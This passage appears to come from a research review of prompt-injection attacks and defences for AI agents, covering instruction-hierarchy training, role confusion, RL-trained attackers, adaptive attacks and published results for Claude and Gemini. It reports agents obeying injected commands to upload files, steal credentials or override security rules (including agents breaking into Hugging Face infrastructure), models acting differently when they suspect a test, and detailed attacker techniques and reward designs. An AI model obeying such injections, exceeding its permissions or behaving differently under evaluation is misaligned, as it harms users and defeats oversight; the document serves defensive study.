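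They trained two models, with 9 and 12 billion parameters, to prefer the correct response to the incorrect one. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of finished responses rather than on rollouts. The researchers then divided each model's performance on tasks with conflicting instructions by its performance on the same kind of task without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 and 19.4 percentage points on average, with gains in every category they tested, including tool use. In one case, the original 9-billion-parameter model tried to run an installation command it found in a software project's documentation. After training, it summarised the project and asked before running anything.

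The training messages contained no tool outputs, so this is better evidence of transfer than the modest gain in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. However, Chen and colleagues did not add their examples to IH-Challenge or test the models against attackers who adapt. In a few cases, the models did better with a conflict than without one, which suggests they had become too defensive.

### When style outweighs the role label

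Training on a hierarchy can work as intended only if the model recognises which role each piece of text belongs to. Special markers show the role, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models also infer it from how the text sounds. Because of this "role confusion", an injected command may succeed if it sounds like something a user would write, even though the markers identify it as tool output.

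To measure it, they placed identical passages of web text between the markers of different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then took real messages from users and marked them as tool outputs. If only the markers mattered, the classifier should have identified almost all of this text as tool output. In four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, it gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, and the tool role at most 20%.

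This confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different texts, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when its internal activations represented the command as least like a user's, and 70% when they represented it as most like one.

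The surrounding texts could have influenced the agent in other ways, so role confusion may not have caused all of the difference. But the relationship remained when Ye and colleagues compared only texts that claimed the same role. Models can also treat text written in the style of their reasoning as if they had generated it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that the same malicious request succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time depending on such changes in presentation.

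Ye and colleagues use these results to distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It might recognise that the text comes from a tool, which would protect it against any command placed there, or it might recognise a familiar kind of attack, which would leave it open to unfamiliar ones. They conclude that current defences rely mainly on recognising familiar attacks. An agent that has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspect may also be less likely to comply when its own user makes one.

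The IH-Challenge results don't show which of these the model learned. GPT-5-Mini-R resisted kinds of attack that were absent from its training, including fake system messages, so it had learned more than a list of known texts. But the trained attacker's growing success shows that this protection did not cover everything a lower-ranking message might contain. Ye and colleagues did not examine GPT-5-Mini-R, but they suggest using their classifiers to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or only adds more patterns for it to recognise. This check could be run on GPT-5-Mini-R by comparing the model before and after training.

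Training against one form of role imitation can help, but the protection may not extend to other forms. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes a two-layer model that learned to track roles in artificial conversations. At first, the model resisted fake role markers but not text whose content imitated another role. After training against imitated content, it resisted that content but became vulnerable to fake markers. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to train against several forms of imitation together and then retest those the model resisted before.

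Developers can also make the role harder to imitate by changing the model's input. Wallace and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a role signal could be attached to every token, instead of relying on markers at the start and end of a message. An attacker who controls only the words of an email could not change that signal, but the model would still have to learn to give it more weight than the style of the text.

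### When software gives outside text a trusted role

Even a model that recognises every role correctly will obey an attacker if the software around it assigns the wrong role. A study by He and colleagues examined this problem in coding agents. Suppose the inbox assistant reads the stranger's email and passes the request to a helper agent. The software starts the helper with a new context and inserts the request as a user message. This moves the request from *C*₄ to *C*₃ in the formula, so the helper may treat it as what the user wants. Similar changes occurred when an agent saved a long-term goal or scheduled a task. Outside text could even reach the system level through a helper's saved configuration.

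He and colleagues tested six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, with 13 harmful objectives such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, allowing up to ten attempts at each. When the hostile instructions stayed in tool outputs, three known types of attack achieved none of the objectives against Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most seven against each of the other three agents. When the software turned those instructions into user messages for a helper, the attacks achieved all 13 objectives against all six agents.

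In one comparison, GPT-5.5 refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when the request came from a file, but started it when the same request arrived as a user message. A separate model that reviewed risky actions correctly classified the action as high risk, but approved it because the user appeared to have asked for it.

More hierarchy training would not correct the helper's mistake, and could make it worse, because the helper is already following the order of roles it sees. The software has to fix the problem, which it could do by recording where each piece of text originally came from and passing that record to both the helper and the reviewer.

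Training can still help the first agent decide whether to pass the request on. Claude Code's main agent was more likely to reject such instructions, and 31.7% of attempts against it succeeded, compared with 100% against Codex. But the attack succeeded every time the request reached a helper as a user message in that test. Training a model to refuse harmful actions whoever requests them also offers some protection. Claude Code refused all 13 objectives when a helper's system-level instructions openly described the harmful behaviour, but carried out all 13 when the harmful code was in a separate file.

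Chen and colleagues describe how OpenAI agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened partly because some of the agents mistook messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

He and colleagues attacked agents that were already trained, but the same software could also mislabel text during reinforcement learning. If a helper agent received a stranger's request as a user message, and the scoring rule rewarded it for doing what the user asked, obeying the stranger would earn a positive advantage. Training agents in teams therefore requires correct role labels in the rollouts and a scoring rule that checks actions against the original user's request.

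## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and retraining on what they find

The simplest way to train an agent to resist injections is to use a fixed set of attacks written in advance. Meta-SecAlign, a training method from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, takes this approach, and the resulting models stopped nearly all the standard injections in agent benchmarks. But attackers that adapted to the models' behaviour succeeded, in one study 96% of the time. Developers can retrain agents on the attacks that such attackers find, although a larger collection of attacks does not always produce a more resistant agent.

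### Preference pairs in Meta-SecAlign

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, take ordinary examples that pair a user's instruction with some data, and insert an instruction from another example into the data. For instance, a request for a recipe might come with data that names a dish and then asks about the origins of yoga. They put the data in a separate message role for untrusted text. The original model then writes a preferred response that answers the user (the recipe) and a rejected response that answers the inserted instruction (the origins of yoga).

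Direct preference optimization then trains the model on these pairs. For an input *x* with preferred response *y*₊ and rejected response *y*₋, it minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)] )

Here π₀ is the model before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls as training raises the probability of the recipe relative to that of the yoga answer.

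An earlier version, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. Models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in an agent's context can be the user's own request. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the inserted instructions at the beginning instead. This raised a 70-billion-parameter model's task success on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5% when there was no attack. Injections succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases when the model wrote its own training responses, and in 7.7% when GPT-5 wrote them.

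The table compares Llama 3.3 70B before and after training, using results from the paper's revised 2026 version. InjecAgent is a simpler benchmark than AgentDojo and gives the agent only the tool its user needs and the tool the attacker wants it to call.

| Measure | Original model | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0.5% |
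| Attack success, WASP (whole attack completed) | 2.4% | 0% |
| Task success without attack, AgentDojo | 59.8% | 84.5% |
| Task success under attack, AgentDojo | 43.4% | 79.5% |
| Task success without attack, WASP | 62.2% | 59.5% |

The large rise in AgentDojo task success is specific to this model. Before training, it often produced no usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop. Training removed both faults, though it is unclear why. Qwen3.6-27B is probably more typical. Its task success fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, while attack success fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

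The training data contained short text exercises but no agent tasks, so these gains transferred to tool use. The model also became better at treating instructions as data. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. They acknowledge that strong adaptive attacks still work. On a text benchmark, an attack that used the model's weights to search for effective wording succeeded in 47.1% of cases.

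### How a model learns to attack

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes RL-Hammer, an attacker built by training Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning. Given a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, RL-Hammer writes an injection for a tool output. A program checks whether the target model then calls the right tool with the right details. The attacker gets a reward of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and GRPO makes the successful kinds of injection more likely. This method requires only access to the target's responses, not its weights.

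This fails against a well-defended target for the same reason that an agent that always obeys learns nothing. Wen and colleagues therefore train the attacker against an easy target and a robust one simultaneously. The attacker gets a reward of 1 for an injection that works on both, α for one that works only on the robust target, and 1 − α for one that works only on the easy target.

Suppose α is 0.5, and two of eight injections work on the easy target while none works on the robust one. The two successes each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures each get −0.58, so the attacker still receives a training signal. As the attacker improves, it sometimes finds an injection that also works on the robust target.

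On 100 held-out InjecAgent goals, an attacker trained against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign succeeded 98% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, which it had not trained against. Attackers trained against the models they attacked succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-4o, 72% on GPT-5 and 77% on Claude 4 Sonnet. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time on any of these models.

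AgentDojo was harder, because an attack there may require several correct steps. RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the same goals came from the user as ordinary requests, the models achieved only 63% and 40% of them, so the injections were not far below real requests in effectiveness.

AutoInject, a later attacker that Chen and colleagues describe in *Learning to Inject*, deals with rare success by adding a second model that compares each new injection with the best one so far. The estimated probability that the new one is better becomes part of the reward, so the attacker can learn even when both injections fail. Removing these comparisons lowered attack success against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks from 36.6% to 25.0%.

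On a set of especially hard AgentDojo tasks, AutoInject succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B in 7 of 32 cases (21.88%). Of six standard templates, one succeeded in a single case (3.12%) and the other five never did. With so few cases, the exact rate is uncertain, but AutoInject clearly found weaknesses that the templates missed. It needed only a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker and at most 260 queries per task.

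AutoInject can also reward the attacker when the agent completes the user's task. On the full benchmark, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of user tasks under these attacks, compared with 80.4% without an attack. A user whose task succeeds has less reason to suspect that the agent also did something else.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, focus on what happens after the first few successes. Standard GRPO reinforces the particular wording of those successes, so the attacker's outputs become more alike and it stops exploring. PISmith rewards varied wording when successes are rare and the outputs have become too predictable. It also multiplies the advantage of each success by

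γ = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − *r̄*) / τ

where *r̄* is the average reward and τ is a threshold above which the multiplier is simply 1. With γ_max = 5, a success counts three times as much when the average reward is half the threshold, and almost five times as much when nearly every attempt fails.

A single PISmith injection succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B in an average of 87% of cases across 13 text benchmarks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for standard GRPO. PISmith trained on only 100 examples from one of these benchmarks. Its success rate fell to 9% without the reward for variety and to 57% without the multiplier.

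More varied training made PISmith stronger against agents too. On AgentDojo, a single injection succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 24% of cases when PISmith had trained only on office tasks, and in 52% after Yin and colleagues added tasks from GitHub. A low success rate may therefore reflect an attacker's narrow training rather than a strong defence.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences to see whether this weakness was common. Some of the defences were against injections and others against jailbreaks by the user, and most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and allowed it a large amount of computation. The attacks used reinforcement learning, model gradients, human attackers, or a search in which a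 language model rewrites the best attempts so far.

Attack success exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Against Meta-SecAlign, it rose from the reported 2% on AgentDojo to 96% under the search attack. Against two defences that mark the untrusted text or repeat the user's request, it rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. Three of four detectors that screen text for injections failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

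The results vary with the attacker's knowledge and resources. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description. Automated attacks also missed weaknesses that people found. In a competition with over 500 participants, the participants collectively succeeded in every selected scenario, whereas the search attack succeeded in 69%.

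Differences in computing budget and access to the target probably explain much of the gap between this study's 96% against Meta-SecAlign and AutoInject's 21.88%. Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attacker to a realistic amount of computing power, and their search could use the target's full output, while AutoInject only needed to know whether the attack had worked. The tasks also differed. The 96% shows that a determined attacker can find weaknesses in the defence, but it doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed in ordinary use.

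Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of manipulated images gave little protection against new ones. Classifiers became robust only when researchers generated fresh attacks against them during training. This suggests using learned attackers to produce training data for agents, which raises the question of what makes one collection of attacks better than another.

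### When more attacks made a weaker agent

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared RL-Hammer and PISmith as sources of training data. Each attacked two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 combinations of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn. They saved every successful injection and retrained the models on each attacker's collection in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which the models learned to copy the actions the original model took when no injection was present. The other was reinforcement learning with a reward that combined security and performance on the user's task.

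They tested the retrained agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks absent from training. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat markers. The other two, TAP and Genetic, are searches that revise an injection up to about 250 times. For each agent, the table shows the number of cases in which the most effective attack against it succeeded. The table also includes the researchers' own attacker, PIPETTE-Red.

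| Model and source of attacks | Training tasks broken | Working attacks | Cases lost after reinforcement learning | Cases lost after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE-Red | 70.54% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
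| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 11 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE-Red | 41.07% | 2,112 | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was the more vulnerable one in three of the four comparisons. The evidence for a real difference is weak. The gap is large only for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning (19 cases against 11), and the other comparisons differ by one or two cases. Even the large gap could be due to chance, since a difference of this size would appear about one time in ten if the two agents were equally vulnerable and their results independent.

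The 40 cases are also unusually difficult, because He and colleagues chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B. The rates therefore do not apply to AgentDojo as a whole.

Llama 3.1 8B completed 40.2% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training, but only 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks and 16.5% after fine-tuning on PISmith's. The low counts after fine-tuning could therefore partly reflect lost ability rather than resistance. Reinforcement learning preserved more task success than fine-tuning in all four comparisons.

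The researchers' explanation is that PISmith's extra attacks mostly repeated a few techniques. Once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming the user's task is already finished, it can earn reward by using that trick on every task. The agent then sees thousands of versions of the same trick and may learn little about others.

RL-Hammer's experiments support the first part of this explanation. Wen and colleagues found that a trained attacker usually used one pattern for all its goals, although separate training runs produced different patterns. When they rewarded variety, the attacker changed capitalization and wording, or added an irrelevant question before the same injection. It scored well on the measures of variety without finding new techniques. PISmith's reward for variety also applies to wording, and that reward weakens once attacks begin to succeed.

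PIPETTE-Red's collection of attacks was the largest, and the agents trained on it were still the most resistant, so having many attacks is not harmful in itself. The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how many kinds of weakness they expose. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* therefore recommends asking vendors how many distinct techniques their tests covered.

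### Rewarding new techniques

To reward new techniques rather than new wording, PIPETTE-Red first has a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent. The description leaves out details of the task, such as names and account numbers. A second model turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then looks for 32 basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce the descriptions. With the descriptions in a matrix *X*, the techniques in *D* and the amount of each technique in *Γ*, it minimises

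½ ‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + α ‖*Γ*‖₁

The first term measures how poorly the techniques reproduce the descriptions. The second penalises using many techniques at once, so each description becomes a mixture of only a few. One technique found this way is to pretend that the current task is complete and then issue new instructions. Another is to present the attacker's goal as an item on the agent's to-do list.

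For each new injection, a language model grades how completely the known techniques explain it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The attacker receives an extra reward of

*r* = success × (1 − grade)

where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it does not. A successful injection with a grade of 0.25 earns an extra 0.75, while a reworded version of a known trick earns almost nothing. PIPETTE-Red updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the descriptions behind the old ones, so the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to an earlier trick.

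He and colleagues used the same grading to check how well each collection's techniques explained the unseen attacks that imitate chat markers. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE-Red's rose to about 0.60. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the first two updates, which is consistent with its additional attacks adding few new techniques.

The score is imperfect evidence, though. The researchers have not checked the grader against human judgment, and PIPETTE-Red trained on rewards from that grader, so it may have learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. PIPETTE-Red also worked on 12 tasks per training step, while the other two attackers worked on four, which could have helped it find more varied attacks even without the new reward. The paper does not show that low variety was the only reason some agents were weaker.

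### Checking each action against the user's request

PIPETTE also changes how the agent trains on these attacks. Before each action, the agent reasons through two checks:

- whether the latest tool output contains instructions or tries to redirect the task
- whether every planned tool call serves a goal that the user authorised

Under the second check, the inbox assistant could use a date from a stranger's email in its summary, but could not follow the email's instruction to forward a file. The agent first learns the format from 384 examples written by the original model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for carrying out the checks and for finishing the task safely.

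A further reward identifies which words led to a good or bad outcome, which GRPO's single advantage for each attempt cannot do. PIPETTE calculates how likely each word would be if the agent had been told to ignore the injection, and how likely if told to obey it. The adjustment depends on

log [ π(word | told to ignore) / π(word | told to obey) ]

If a word has a probability of 0.6 under the first instruction and 0.2 under the second, the result is log 3, or about 1.10. PIPETTE subtracts the average for the batch, limits the difference to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the word's advantage. If the average were zero, this word's advantage would rise by 0.11. The agent never sees these hints when it writes its response.

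The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen3-4B, using the attack that imitates chat markers. All three trained versions learned from PIPETTE-Red's attacks.

| Training | Attack success | Task success under attack | Task success without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| Outcome and checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
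| Outcome, checks and word-level reward | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

The outcome reward alone accounts for most of the fall in attack success. The checks mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack, which suggests that it learned from them to ignore the injection and keep using the rest of the tool output. The final rise in ordinary task success, from 61.86% to 64.95%, is a difference of three tasks (63 of 97 instead of 60). This is good evidence that training did not make the agent much worse, but it only weakly suggests an improvement.

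Filters can achieve similarly low attack success, but the agent completes far fewer tasks. With PromptGuard, which discards any tool output it flags, the same attack succeeded only 0.24% of the time on Qwen3-4B, and the agent completed only 16.19% of its tasks under attack.

### Persistent attackers against PIPETTE

The two search attacks were a harder test. The next table gives results for the same 40 difficult cases. SecOPD is another training method, in which the agent learns from a teacher model that sees the tool outputs without the injection. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instruction hierarchy before releasing it.

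| Model and defence | Attack success, TAP | Attack success, Genetic | Task success, Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
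| GPT-OSS-20B, as released | 50.0% | 92.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 82.5% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE reduced the number of cases lost to the stronger search from 37 to four, a large effect even in a small test. The differences on Llama 3.1 8B are much less certain, because the undefended model lost only seven cases and Meta-SecAlign lost five.

A stronger attacker would probably succeed more often. The searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write injections and stopped after about 250 attempts. The stronger search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-8B in 12.5% of cases, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for Meta-SecAlign with their own search. The models and tasks may differ, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 10% as an upper limit for PIPETTE.

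The searches also had no information about PIPETTE's checks. Attacks on MELON were more successful with such information. Nasr and colleagues describe one type of attack that presents the harmful action as a necessary step towards the user's goal. This might get past a check on whether each action serves the goal, especially if the agent cannot tell which steps are necessary.

PIPETTE-Red trained only against the original model, so it could not find weaknesses that appeared during retraining. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and suggest that an attacker starting again from the original model might succeed too rarely against the retrained agent to learn much. Training the attacker and the agent together would let the attacker adapt as the agent improves, although attackers in self-play can settle on a single strategy.

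## Claude and Gemini: training against injection and an outside test

Google and Anthropic both train their commercial models on injections and publish how often attacks still succeed. Google has described one round of this training for Gemini 2.5 in detail. Anthropic has published less about its method but more test results. A public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models provides a partly independent check.

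### Attacking Gemini 2.0 to train Gemini 2.5

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0, trained Gemini 2.5 on the successful attacks, and then attacked the new model. The tests resemble the inbox example. The conversation already contains a private detail, such as a passport number, when the user asks for a summary of the latest email. That email contains an instruction to send the detail to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the detail or the earlier conversation, so the same injection has to work across many conversations.

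Four automated methods wrote the injections:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to write injections and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the attacker's tool call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries many rewordings and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired tool call. It needs only the responses, not their probabilities.
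- Linear Generation adapts successful injections to new situations, which produced many thousands of training examples.

Gemini 2.0 had little resistance to injection on its own. In every setting, at least one of the first three methods produced an injection that worked in over 70% of the test conversations, and a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

Google used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemini 2.5 on example responses that ignored the injection. The researchers collected these by adding a warning to the prompt so that the model would ignore the injection. A second model then filtered out any response that still followed the injection or failed to do what the user had asked. Google also used reinforcement learning, which needs no example responses, to train Gemini 2.5 on attacks.

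The training examples included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool, which the researchers kept for testing. The table shows how often the best injection from each method obtained a passport number.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
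| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points. Attacks built from random tokens almost stopped working, but attacks in ordinary language remained effective, and TAP's success rate against the calendar tool fell very little. TAP found its best injection there with 2,160 queries to the model, far more than the roughly 250 attempts it had in the PIPETTE tests.

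Gemini 2.5 looked much more resistant when tested with old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections written against Gemini 2.0, attack success fell from 92% to 18%, even though the five tools in these prompts were absent from the training examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance if they had used only these attacks. The same mistake made the fixed defences in Nasr and colleagues' study look strong.

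The comparison is between two generations of Gemini, not one model with and without the training. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language, in which case the training helped more than the table suggests. But other changes between the generations may also have made it more resistant. The training did not obviously harm the model's general quality, since Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences.

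Against TAP, the strongest attack, adding a warning to the prompt helped more than training did. When the researchers placed a warning after the tool output not to reveal private information, TAP succeeded with the calendar tool 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. But such a warning can also stop an assistant from sharing a detail with someone the user trusts.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the 1% figure

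Anthropic described its method in a post released with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. During reinforcement learning, it exposes Claude to injections in simulated web content and rewards the model for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even if they seem urgent or appear to come from an authority.

The post gives results for Claude's Chrome browser extension. The attacker, an automated system that tries and combines techniques known to work, had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

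| Model | Model only | With earlier safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic calls the last result a 1% success rate and says it is still a meaningful risk. Most of the protection comes from the safeguards, mainly classifiers that scan untrusted content and change how Claude proceeds when they detect an attack. The safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, and the older Sonnet 4 reached 2.0% with the same safeguards. Without them, Sonnet 4's rate was 13.8% and Opus 4.5's was 8.0%, and training can have contributed only to that difference. Even that difference may have other causes, because the post doesn't compare Opus 4.5 with a version that had no injection training.

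Even when few individual attempts succeed, a persistent attacker can still have a high chance of succeeding at least once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different test, in which the security company Gray Swan used especially strong attacks. The attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

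If every attempt had the same independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on those mostly fail. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker.

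### Results for newer Claude models

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

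Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's pre-release tests, covers these settings separately. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario, in environments absent from Claude's training.

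The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned in writing before they acted.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
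| Computer use | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Opus 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 even without safeguards. Still, about 45 of the 8,000 coding attempts succeeded, across a third of the scenarios. In the browser test, the safeguards included a scan of incoming content and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, which together stopped nearly every attack. Results with these safeguards on don't show the large differences between models. Without them, browser attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, but with them no attack succeeded against either.

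Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports much higher rates in the coding test. Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 (31 of 40 scenarios). Safeguards that scan tool outputs reduced this to 2.05% (18 of 40). Without safeguards, Shade's success rate against Opus 5 was 2.68% (27 of 40), almost five times the July figure.

A change in the test may explain much of this. When Anthropic's filters for risky cybersecurity or biology requests stop one of its newer models from answering, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the September tests were the first to include these substitutions. Mythos 5's rate was 0.45% in July, while that of Fable 5, a version of the same model with stricter filters, was 9.70% in September. Sonnet 5, for which the card mentions no substitutions, stayed at 0.3%. Opus 4.8 had been much easier to attack in July,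 so it may account for many of the new successful attacks, although Gray Swan could also have strengthened Shade between the tests.

Fable 5.1 did far better on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, a fixed collection of 1,804 attacks by human competitors across 37 scenarios. Without injection-specific safeguards, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. Most successes were in computer use, where the chance was 4.1% with 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, at 9.2% with 15 attempts.

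Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the filters blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 would therefore step in less often, so injection rates for Fable 5.1 may not apply to its successor. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a low injection rate in the laboratory could underestimate the risk in ordinary use.

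### Gemini 4

Attacks in the same Gray Swan benchmark rarely succeed against Google's newest models. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon and none succeeded against its successor, Carbon. The article doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether Google's other safeguards were active.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls Argon's resistance to injection world class, but complains that Google's 217-page safety report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. Argon was also much more aware than earlier Gemini models that it was being evaluated, so the doubt about Fable 5.2's behaviour in tests applies to it too.

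Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes defenses beyond the model itself. Classifiers scan emails, files and web pages before Gemini plans its next step. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to, and a separate agent is designed to require the user's confirmation before high-impact actions. If the stranger's email got past the classifiers and fooled Gemini, these later checks could still stop Gemini from sending the file.

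### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The platform hid the models' names. The 41 scenarios covered tool use (18), coding (15) and computer use (8). Four of them were part of a trial round that the main results leave out. OpenAI also used some of the scenarios in its work on GPT-Red.

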